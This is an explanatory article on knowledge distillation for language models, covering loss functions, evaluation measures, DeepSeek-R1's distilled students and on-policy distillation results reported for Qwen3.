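# Knowledge distillation: how abilities and hidden traits pass from teacher models to student models

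## What is distillation, and what does the student receive?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger, and developers usually want a student that performs almost as well but costs much less to run. They have distilled image classifiers, speech recognisers and translation systems, and now routinely use the method to build large language models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's Gemma and Gemini and Apple's AFM among the model families that benefited from distillation during their initial training. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) names Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, three Chinese families whose developers distil at a later stage. DeepSeek released six students alongside its R1 reasoning model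 in January 2025.

Depending on the case, the student may receive a long list of probabilities, ordinary text, or a set of scores for its own writing. Understanding these differences requires some idea of how a language model produces text.

### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given some text, it computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more likely next token. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

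Developers first train a model on a huge collection of text. At each position, the model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This penalty is called the cross-entropy, and training lowers it by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers then usually continue training in one of two ways. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. The model that this further training starts from is called the base model.

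In ordinary training, the target at each position is a hard label, which gives one token a probability of one and all others zero. Distillation in its original form replaces the hard label with the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, called the teacher distribution or soft labels.

Given the text "The capital of Australia is", a teacher with a vocabulary of only three tokens might assign them logits of 4, 2 and 0.

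| Next token | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Paris | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Temperature, written T, is a number that divides every logit before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ is its probability. When the temperature T is 1, the formula is the ordinary softmax. Raising T flattens the distribution, which gives unlikely tokens a larger share of the probability but doesn't change how the tokens rank.

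### The distillation loss

The student's loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, mixes the hard label with the soft ones. In the form that Busbridge and colleagues use for language models, leaving out a small term for numerical stability, it is

Loss = (1 − λ) · [−log q(y)] + λ · T² · [−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ]

The first bracket is the usual cross-entropy, where y is the correct token and q(y) is the student's probability for it at temperature 1. The second is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q, both at temperature T. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. Raising the temperature shrinks the soft labels' gradient roughly as 1/T², so the factor T² compensates to keep that balance roughly the same.

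The second bracket has a useful reading. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write it as the teacher's entropy, which measures how spread out the teacher distribution is, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

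The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the divergence by the same amount. The divergence also depends on the order of P and Q. For the two columns of probabilities in the table, it is 0.12 in one order and 0.16 in the other. It is called forward KL when the teacher comes first and reverse KL when the student does. The choice between them matters most when the student cannot match the teacher exactly.

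### What the wrong answers are worth

A student could give Canberra 0.87, as the teacher does, but swap the other two probabilities, with 0.12 on Paris and 0.02 on Sydney. Against the hard label "Canberra", its loss is 0.14, the same as for a student that copies the teacher perfectly. Against the teacher distribution, its divergence is 0.20 at temperature 1 and 0.62 at temperature 2, including the factor T². Only the soft labels can correct this mistake, and the correction is useful because a model that ranks Sydney above Paris has learned something about Australia that the right answer alone does not contain.

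Researchers trained models on other models' predictions before this was called "distillation". Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed large ensembles, groups of models whose predictions are averaged, into single smaller, faster models, usually without significant loss in performance. They had in mind handheld computers, hearing aids and web companies with enormous test sets. Their small model learned to reproduce the ensemble's logits directly.

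Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, named the method, introduced the temperature, and showed that their loss becomes equivalent to matching logits when the temperature is very high. They also argued that the relative probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers show how it generalises. A picture of a BMW, for example, has only a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. When the teacher is confident, these probabilities are too close to zero to have much effect on the loss. *Dark knowledge*, a talk by the same researchers, gives the example of an ensemble that sees a dog and assigns "cow" a probability of one in a million and "car" one in a billion. Softening raises these to 0.05 and 0.005. The talk also notes that with N classes, a hard label conveys at most log N bits on average,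 or about 3.3 bits per image for the ten digits.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" shows how much soft labels can help a student. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at temperature 20. In a second experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they raised one number, its built-in bias for that digit. It had learned about the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits.

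A speech recogniser trained on all the data with hard labels classified 58.9% of test frames (short slices of sound) correctly. When trained on only 3% of the data, still with hard labels, it reached 44.5% and then got worse. When trained on the same 3% with soft labels from the model that had seen all the data, it settled at 57.0%.

These are small classifiers with a fixed set of answers, and the lesson about temperature has not fully carried over to language models. Busbridge and colleagues trained language models of up to 12.6 billion parameters (weights) and got their best students at temperature 1, which applies no softening. Researchers also don't agree on why soft labels help. Busbridge and colleagues mention several explanations, including that the teacher's probabilities for wrong answers carry information, that soft labels keep the student from fitting its data too closely, and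 that they reduce noise in learning. The missing-digit experiment is hard to explain without the first, but it doesn't rule out the others.

### Distributions, text and scores

The teacher distribution gives the student the most information, but it is also the hardest to get. It requires the teacher's score for every token in the vocabulary at every position, which in practice means having the teacher's weights. Plain position-by-position matching also requires both models to use the same vocabulary. Companies that distil their own models can meet these requirements, as can anyone using a teacher with published weights. Customers of a closed model get less information. According to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, the interface returns probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and newer reasoning models may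 not support every option. Anthropic provides an interface for software written for OpenAI's models, but the field for these probabilities is always empty, according to its documentation page *OpenAI SDK 相容性*.

Text is much easier to obtain. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked on machine translation, where a model assigns a probability to an entire sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probabilities over all possible sentences, but their number grows exponentially with length. Instead, Kim and Rush trained a teacher, had it translate the whole training set, and kept the best translation that a search could find for each sentence. They then trained the student on those translations as if people had written them. For German to English, the translation they kept held on average only 1.3% of the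 teacher's probability, but their best student lost little quality while running ten times faster than the teacher.

Most distillation from closed models follows this pattern. The teacher's text is synthetic data, meaning training data generated by a model. The procedure is called off-policy distillation because the student learns from text it did not write. It requires only the ability to send prompts and save the replies, and the two models can have different vocabularies.

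Text sampled from the teacher still reflects its probabilities, but gives the student less information than the full distribution would. If the teacher is asked for the capital of Australia 1,000 times, it will answer Canberra about 867 times, Sydney 117 times and Paris 16 times. A student trained on all the answers will move towards the same proportions. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the American AI company Thinking Machines, makes the general point that sampled text is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution and leads to the same objective as training on the distribution itself. But a long answer contains thousands of contexts, and most of them occur only once in the training data, so the student sees one sample at each instead of the whole distribution. Kim and Rush's shortcut loses more information because it always keeps the most likely sentence it finds, so the student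 never sees the teacher's less likely alternatives.

A student can also be trained on its own answers, which is called on-policy distillation. The student generates an answer, and the teacher assigns a probability to each token in it. The simplest score for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus that of the student's. If the student wrote "Sydney" with a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gives it 0.12, the score is about −1.6, and training makes "Sydney" less likely. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, commonly gives one score for the entire answer. Li and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail. The teacher may score only the token the student chose, the handful of tokens to which the student gave the highest probabilities, or the full vocabulary. Scoring the full vocabulary conveys the most information but takes the most memory.

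Scoring an answer takes the teacher little compute, since it reads the answer in one pass and generates nothing. But the developer needs a teacher that accepts text it didn't write and returns probabilities for it, and the probabilities that OpenAI's page describes are for the model's own replies. A developer who can get only text from a teacher can still have it grade whole answers or, in one of the methods that Song and Zheng survey, write criteria for a good one. This provides a judgement on the answer, but no token-by-token scores.

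### Three measures of success

Suppose a student scores 30 on a test before distillation and 66 afterwards, and the teacher scores 75. The announcement of the model will probably feature the share of the teacher's score that the student retains, which is 66/75, or 88%. This figure is easy to understand, but it makes distillation look more effective than it was, because the student already had 40% of the teacher's score (30/75) beforehand.

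The gap recovery rate corrects for the starting point. It is the share of the initial gap between student and teacher that distillation closes:

(student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

In the example the gap was 45 points and the student gained 36, so the rate is 80%. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* defines the rate this way, and its sequel, *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026), explains that 0% means no progress towards the teacher, 100% means the student matches the teacher, and anything higher means the student outperforms it. A student that gets worse has a negative rate. Hinton's small digit network went from 146 errors to 74 with a teacher that made 67, so it closed 91% of the gap.

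The same result can look very different depending on whether a report gives the student's score as a share of the teacher's or the share of the original gap that remains. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) distilled a model with 14 billion parameters into one with 4 billion and tested both on mathematics and science. The student gained 10.3 points and finished at around 29, compared with the teacher's 42. It reached about 70% of the teacher's score, but 55.5% of the original gap remained.

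The gap recovery rate is unreliable when the gap is small, because it divides by the gap. If the teacher scores 72 and the untrained student 70, one point of improvement counts as 50%, and that point may be luck. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of students with fewer than a billion parameters, therefore gives the change in points next to every rate. Relying on one average can also hide large differences between skills. In writing summaries, the study's student closed 92% of the gap on length but 12% on faithfulness to the source.

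Both measures use only totals. Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's on each input, errors included. A teacher that gets 75 of 100 questions right and a student that gets 66 right could give the same answer to as many as 91 questions or as few as 41, and their scores would be the same either way. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues measure fidelity by the share of inputs on which both models have the same top answer, and by the average KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's, which also includes the probabilities given to wrong answers.

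Raw agreement between student and teacher can be misleading, because two good models will often agree even if neither has learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. Because of their accuracies alone, the first can agree with the third on at most 60% of inputs, while the second must agree with it on at least 70%. To account for this, they train a second student in the same way from a different teacher. If that student agrees with the first teacher as often as the first student does, the agreement comes from general competence.

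High fidelity and a high score are also separate goals. Acikgoz and colleagues found that the divergence between student and teacher kept falling after the student's accuracy had peaked. A student that matched its teacher perfectly would repeat all the teacher's mistakes, so it could not score higher.

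## How much of a reasoning model's ability survives in a smaller student?

A reasoning model writes out worked steps, called a reasoning trace, before answering. A trace can run to thousands of tokens as the model tries an approach, checks the result and sometimes starts again. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used reinforcement learning to train its R1 model to reason this way, then trained six much smaller students on R1's traces. The distillation was off-policy and used only text.

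### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek built the model. The researchers fine-tuned a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on a few thousand long worked examples, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and logic problems with answers that a program could check. They used the resulting model to generate a large set of traces and fine-tuned the original base model on them. A second round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

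The students were trained on the same set of traces. For each problem, the researchers sampled several answers and kept only the correct ones, a procedure called rejection sampling. Where no simple rule could check an answer, they had another of their models, DeepSeek-V3, compare it with a reference solution. They also threw out traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples. They then added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks, partly from V3's training data.

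The full set holds 804,745 samples averaging about 5,400 tokens each, or roughly 4.3 billion tokens in total. Almost half the samples are mathematics and a quarter are code. Science and engineering make up little more than 1%.

DeepSeek used this data to fine-tune six models with published weights, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. This was ordinary fine-tuning on the text of the samples, with two or three passes through the data. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the students, although the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that adding it afterwards brought significant further gains.

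An earlier version of R1 wrote the reasoning traces, and the finished R1 learned from the same 800,000 samples as the students. Unlike them, it had a far larger base model and a final round of reinforcement learning. R1's scores are probably still a reasonable stand-in for the teacher's. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the last two intermediate versions solved 30% and 33%, and R1 solved 34%.

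### What the students kept

DeepSeek tested the students on four main benchmarks. AIME 2024 is an American high-school mathematics competition with 30 difficult problems. MATH-500 contains 500 mathematics problems, most of them easier. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, and LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over repeated attempts, with the share of R1's score in brackets.

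| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (671B) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0 (88%) | 94.5 (97%) | 65.2 (91%) | 57.5 (87%) |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 (91%) | 94.3 (97%) | 62.1 (87%) | 57.2 (87%) |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 (87%) | 93.9 (97%) | 59.1 (83%) | 53.1 (81%) |
| Llama student, 8B | 50.4 (63%) | 89.1 (92%) | 49.0 (69%) | 39.6 (60%) |
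| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 (70%) | 92.8 (95%) | 49.1 (69%) | 37.6 (57%) |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 (36%) | 83.9 (86%) | 33.8 (47%) | 16.9 (26%) |

The 32B student has about a twentieth of R1's parameters and gets at least 87% of R1's score on every test. The losses grow quickly below 14 billion parameters and depend heavily on the task. The smallest student gets 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 26% on LiveCodeBench. An easy test can therefore make a small student look almost as good as its teacher.

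Multiple-choice questions also make weak students look more capable than they are. Each GPQA question has four options, so guessing earns about 25 points. The 1.5B student scored 33.8, fewer than nine points above chance. After subtracting chance from both the student's and R1's scores, the 1.5B student retains 19% of R1's performance instead of 47%, and the 32B student retains 80% instead of 87%.

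Students of similar size perform differently depending on the model they started from. The 7B Qwen student, which started from a model specialised in mathematics, beats the 8B Llama student by five points on AIME, ties with it on science and falls behind on code. The 70B Llama student has the best science score of the six but trails the 32B Qwen student on AIME by less than one problem. The training data contained few science samples, so the GPQA scores probably depend a good deal on what each base model already knew.

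Some of the loss is in reliability, since these students can often find the right answer but don't find it every time. DeepSeek also had each model attempt every AIME problem 64 times and took its most common answer. This raised R1's score from 79.8 to 86.7 and the 7B student's from 55.5 to 83.3, or 96% of R1's score. The 70B student matched R1. The smallest student reached only 52.7, so repetition doesn't recover all of the loss, and running a small model 64 times also cancels much of the saving from using one.

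Calculating the gap recovery rate requires the students' scores before distillation, which DeepSeek's results don't include. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for the 32B student's base model, Qwen2.5-32B, of 16.8 on AIME 2024, 70.1 on MATH-500 and 34.9 on GPQA Diamond. Distillation therefore closed 89% of the gap to R1 on both mathematics tests and 74% on science. The student reached 97% of R1's score on MATH-500, but this looks less impressive given that the base model had already reached 72%.

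These rates are approximate because they combine results from two teams that used different test settings. At the lower sampling temperature that DeepSeek used, Hu and colleagues measured somewhat higher scores for the base model, which lowers the rates to 88% for AIME, 86% for MATH-500 and 69% for GPQA. GPQA, the science test, still has the lowest rate of the three.

DeepSeek reported the students' results only for mathematics, science and code. Although more than a fifth of the training samples were for general tasks, the scores don't measure how well the students write, recall facts or refuse dangerous requests.

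### Distillation against reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gave R1 its ability, so a developer might apply it directly to the small model instead of using a teacher. DeepSeek compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy on the 800,000 samples and the other with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. At each step, the second copy wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of more than five million answers.

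The distilled copy scored 72.6 on AIME 2024, and the copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 47.0. On LiveCodeBench the scores were 57.2 and 40.2, and on GPQA Diamond 62.1 and 55.0. The scores were much closer on MATH-500, at 94.3 and 91.6. Reinforcement learning closed about half of the original gap to R1 on AIME, but distillation worked far better on the hardest problems.

DeepSeek had even less success with reinforcement learning on some smaller models. In early experiments with one model of 7 billion parameters and another of 16 billion, the answers grew longer and more repetitive without any meaningful improvement on AIME. A different 7B model, Qwen2-Math-7B, reached 22.3 on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9 for its standard fine-tuned version, but the 7B student, which started from a newer base, scored 55.5.

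A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward what the model already sometimes produces. If a small model almost never abandons a failing approach and tries another, training has little to reinforce. A teacher's trace contains many examples of this behaviour, which the student can copy directly. Hu and colleagues make a similar argument, and the wording of their models' answers, discussed below, supports it.

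The comparison leaves out the cost of the teacher. DeepSeek reports that training R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. About two-thirds of that went on R1-Zero, an earlier model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. The total excludes the training of the base model. The result shows that a developer with access to a good teacher should use it before spending heavily on reinforcement learning for a small model. It doesn't show that distillation can replace reinforcement learning, because the 32B student depended on a very large model trained that way. DeepSeek concludes that developers who want to go beyond the best existing teacher may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

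The result also depends on the quality of the reinforcement learning, and a better procedure might have narrowed the gap. Later projects applied their own reinforcement learning procedures to the same base model. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the best of these models on AIME 2024, DAPO-32B, scored 50.6, slightly above DeepSeek's 47.0 but still 22 points below the distilled student. Developers can also combine the two methods. DeepSeek saw further gains when it applied reinforcement learning to its distilled students.

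### How few examples are enough

A student can get most of the improvement from far fewer than DeepSeek's 800,000 samples. Hu and colleagues had R1 answer each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 once, and it got 85.4% of them right. They kept the roughly 134 wrong answers and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the whole set for five passes.

The table compares the result with the other versions of this model. The figures in brackets are gap recovery rates, with R1 as the teacher.

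| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 | 70.1 | 34.9 |
| Reinforcement learning (DeepSeek) | 47.0 (48%) | 91.6 (79%) | 55.0 (55%) |
| 920 R1 traces (Hu and colleagues) | 61.2 (70%) | 93.8 (87%) | 60.0 (69%) |
| 800,000 samples (DeepSeek) | 72.6 (89%) | 94.3 (89%) | 62.1 (74%) |
| R1, for comparison | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

With about a thousandth of the data, the student made four-fifths of the improvement on AIME and nearly all of it on the other two tests. The extra data helped mostly on the hardest problems.

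The training took less than three hours on 16 GPUs. Hu and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning on a model of this size typically takes more than 64 GPUs over 48 hours, which is at least 60 times as much computing. The comparison again excludes the computing used to make R1.

Two earlier projects, s1 and LIMO, had also reported large improvements from small sets of carefully selected examples. According to Hu and colleagues, both started from the "Instruct" version of Qwen2.5, which had typically already been through reinforcement learning, so it was hard to tell how much the examples had contributed. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from the base model, and they didn't select their examples for quality.

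The training problems came from the same competition as the main test, which could have given the student an advantage. But the student also did well on two competitions held after R1's release. It scored 50.0 on AIME 2025 and 34.6 on the February 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament, where the best models trained by reinforcement learning scored 33.3 and 20.9. It also improved outside mathematics, from 52.3 to 75.1 on MMLU-Pro, which includes questions on law, economics and psychology.

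Gains over a base model can be misleading, however, because base models haven't learned to follow instructions and their scores can change a great deal with the prompt. Qwen2.5-32B scored 70.1 on MATH-500 when given only the question, but 41.7 with the prompt the researchers used for the student. Part of any student's gain comes from learning to answer in the expected form.

### What a trace teaches

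The 920 examples are unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics. The base model probably already knew most of what it needed and learned from the traces how to use it. Before training, Qwen2.5-32B solved 16.8% of the AIME 2024 problems on an average attempt, but it solved 46.9% at least once in eight attempts. After training, it solved 82.7% at least once in eight attempts, so the student could also solve problems that the base model almost never solved.

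The most obvious change was in length, with answers to AIME problems averaging 1,148 tokens for the base model and 13,975 for the student. R1's traces are also full of words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", which mark a doubt or a change of direction. Hu and colleagues found these words throughout the student's answers, but hardly ever in those of the base model or DAPO-32B. Reinforcement learning had made DAPO-32B's answers longer without teaching it to reason this way.

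To find out whether the words themselves mattered, the researchers blocked the student from producing them. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2 to 50.3, about the same as DAPO-32B's. On the easier MATH-500 it lost only two points. The student still changed direction and questioned its own work, but it used different words and sometimes switched to Chinese. The average number of times an answer tried a new approach, as counted by GPT-4o, fell from 7.9 to 4.4 per AIME problem.

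The student had evidently learned more than a vocabulary. But the experiment can't show exactly how much the changes of direction contribute to accuracy, because the banned list included words as common as "but" and "me". Avoiding such words makes a model's sentences unnatural, which alone could make it somewhat less accurate.

In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) had one model write reasoning traces and then shortened each trace one token at a time. At each step they deleted the token whose removal least reduced the probability the model gave to the remaining trace and the answer. They then trained weaker 7-billion-parameter models on traces of various lengths.

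Students trained on these shortened traces did better than students whose traces had lost the same number of tokens at random, so a trace's content matters as well as its length. Even the students with randomly thinned traces outperformed the untrained model. When the researchers sorted the tokens by function, equations and mathematical symbols were kept the longest, while pronouns and other references were removed early.

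This seems to conflict with the importance of "wait" and "alternatively" because the problems were very different. Singh and Hakkani-Tür sorted the tokens of solutions to grade-school arithmetic problems, which are mostly calculation and rarely need a second approach. In competition problems, the first idea often fails, so the ability to notice this and change course matters more.

Traces also help students that act instead of answering questions. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) distilled Google's Gemini 3 Pro into the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B to make an agent that operates websites. The teacher attempted 3,000 tasks on copies of sites such as a forum, an online shop and a code repository. The student trained on the 2,322 attempts that a judge, also based on Gemini, rated successful. At each step, it learned to write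 the teacher's reasoning and then its action.

On WebArena, a benchmark that uses the same sites with different tasks, the student improved from 31.0% to 41.5%, while the teacher scored 51.2%. When Lù and Reddy trained the student on the same actions without the reasoning, it reached only 33.6%. Training with the reasoning closed 52% of the gap to the teacher, compared with 13% without it, so three-quarters of the improvement depended on the reasoning.

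This result could mean that the student learned from the content of the teacher's reasoning, or simply that it performs better when it writes some reasoning before it acts. A student trained on actions alone probably stops writing reasoning. As future work, Lù and Reddy suggest separating the two explanations by training the student on reasoning it wrote itself, paired with the teacher's correct actions.

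Their other experiments partly support DeepSeek's decision to keep only correct samples. A student trained without the judge's filter had more data but scored 37.0%, no better than one trained on 715 successful attempts. The wrong answers in the 920-example study did no obvious harm, but Hu and colleagues didn't train a second student on the correct answers alone, so the wrong ones may have lowered the student's score by a few points.

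The web agent also recovered less of its teacher's ability than the 32B student of R1 did, especially on unfamiliar and longer tasks. On WorkArena, which uses business software absent from the training data, it closed 39% of the gap. On the longer, multi-step tasks of WorkArena++, it improved from 2.2% to 9.7% while the teacher scored 41.6%, so it closed 19% of the gap. Smaller students again recovered less. On WebArena, a student with 4 billion parameters closed 41% of the gap and one with 2 billion closed 13%.

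### Students since R1

R1's students prompted many similar projects, and the original students' scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu et al., January 2026) presented DASD-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter student of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The student scored 88.5 on AIME 2024 (R1 scored 79.8), 83.3 on AIME 2025 (R1 about 75) and 68.4 on GPQA Diamond (R1 71.5). A year after R1's release, a model less than 1% of its size had passed it in competition mathematics and nearly matched it in science.

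The student was trained on 448,000 samples, a little over half as many as DeepSeek's. But better distillation is only part of the explanation. The teacher and the student's starting model were both newer, and the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, belongs to a family whose developers had already used distillation. The new student scored only two to three points higher than Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size and generation, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which scored 81.3 on AIME 2025 and 65.8 on GPQA Diamond.

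Yan and colleagues still fine-tuned the student on the teacher's text, but began with answers sampled at a low temperature, which are more alike and easier to learn. They then moved to answers sampled at a higher temperature, which cover more of the ways the teacher might solve a problem. In a test with 50,000 mathematics answers, the varied set was harder for the student to fit but produced better results.

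They also favoured answers to which the teacher gave a high probability and the student a low one. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the student's probability for every token in the sample, even when that probability is already higher than the teacher's. In the earlier example, the student gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gave it 0.12, so training on a sampled answer of "Sydney" would push the student further from the teacher. This risk is smaller for answers to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does.

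The last change dealt with a weakness of all off-policy distillation. During training the student continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. One early error can lead it into a situation it never saw in training, where it is likely to make more errors. Yan and colleagues had the trained student write answers, which they cut off at random points and gave to the teacher to finish. They trained the student on the teacher's continuations that passed their quality checks. A small amount of this data raised the student's scores further and made its answers shorter.

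## What changes when the teacher grades the student's own attempts?

A student trained on the teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes. Yan and colleagues tried to repair this weakness, which matters more as answers get longer. Suppose the student has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each token of writing something the teacher never would. It will get through 100 tokens without a slip about 90% of the time, and 1,000 tokens about 37% of the time. It will almost certainly slip within 14,000 tokens, roughly the average length of an AIME answer from the student that Hu and colleagues trained on R1's traces.

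A student trained on its teacher's text has to continue from its own text when it is used, a mismatch researchers call exposure bias. Many of the student's mistakes are harmless, but a bad one can lead to others. Training on reasoning traces only partly solves the problem. R1's traces contain many examples of R1 recovering from its own mistakes, but a small student makes different ones.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training answers itself, mistakes included, and the teacher only scores them. Thinking Machines took the idea partly from DAGGER, a 2010 algorithm in which a teacher judges the situations the learner reaches.

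### One step of training

At each training step, the student answers a batch of prompts and the teacher reads the answers. Each token yₜ then receives the score introduced earlier, which in symbols is

scoreₜ = log T(yₜ) − log S(yₜ)

where T and S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, given the prompt and everything the student has written so far. The software adjusts the student's weights to make tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely, and the student writes new answers for the next step.

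Imagine that a student can continue a mathematics problem in three ways. Two work equally well, and the third leads nowhere. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, while the student gives each a third. Either good approach then scores +0.39 and the bad one −2.81. The student picks each equally often, so its average score is −0.68. The reverse KL divergence between the two models is 0.68. The average score is always the reverse KL with its sign changed, so raising one lowers the other. Over whole answers, training therefore minimises

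Loss = E[ Σₜ KL(Sₜ ‖ Tₜ) ]

where E is the average over answers that the student writes, and Sₜ and Tₜ are the two models' distributions at position t.

The score works like the reward in reinforcement learning, except that every token gets its own score. So reinforcement learning software often needs little modification to train this way. Thinking Machines changed one line of its code.

Thinking Machines illustrates these scores with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave its heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the misleading phrases. It didn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from what the student had already written. A reward based only on the final answer would have marked the attempt as wrong without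 identifying where the student made the mistake.

### Coverage or commitment

The forward KL, which puts the teacher's distribution first, is another possible objective. The table compares it with the reverse KL for the same teacher and two imperfect students.

| Student | Good approach A | Good approach B | Bad approach | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
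| Committed | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

The forward KL weights each option by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalises the committed student for neglecting approach B, which the teacher would take half the time. It is therefore lower for the even student. The reverse KL is lower for the committed student because it weights each option by the student's own probability. The committed student rarely reaches approach B, so neglecting it adds almost nothing to the reverse KL, but the even student spends a third of its attempts on the bad approach, and the reverse KL penalises it for that.

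Researchers therefore call the forward KL mode-covering and the reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in a distribution. Mode-seeking is often enough for a model that needs one correct solution, but mode-covering is more useful when a developer wants varied answers or plans to sample many attempts and keep the best.

A student that could match the teacher exactly would end up in the same place either way, but the two divergences take it there by different routes. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, derive how strongly each one pushes on the student's logits. Under the forward KL, the upward push on a token is the teacher's probability minus the student's. Under the reverse KL, it is

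S(v) · [KL(S‖T) − log(S(v) / T(v))]

For the committed student, the push towards approach B is 0.47 under the forward KL and 0.08 under the reverse. The reverse KL multiplies the push by S(v), so a token the student almost never writes gets almost no push, even if the teacher gives it a high probability.

On-policy training is similarly limited because the teacher can score only what the student writes. Developers therefore usually start with ordinary off-policy distillation, which introduces the student to new ways of answering, and then switch to on-policy distillation, which teaches it to choose among them.

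### Costs and scores

Alibaba's Qwen team used this two-phase recipe for six of its smaller models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the second phase with reinforcement learning. Both start from the same 8-billion-parameter student and use only math and coding prompts.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
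| Off-policy distillation | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation produced better scores on every test with a tenth of the computing. The Qwen team measured the GPU hours, though some press reports credit the figures to Thinking Machines, which reprinted the table in a post and cited Qwen's report.

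The Qwen team's teachers were Qwen3-32B, which scores 81.4 on AIME 2024, and Qwen3-235B-A22B, which scores 85.7. On-policy distillation closed 73% of the remaining gap to the first or 63% of the gap to the second. The 1,800 hours don't include the time spent training either teacher, and both teachers had themselves been trained with reinforcement learning.

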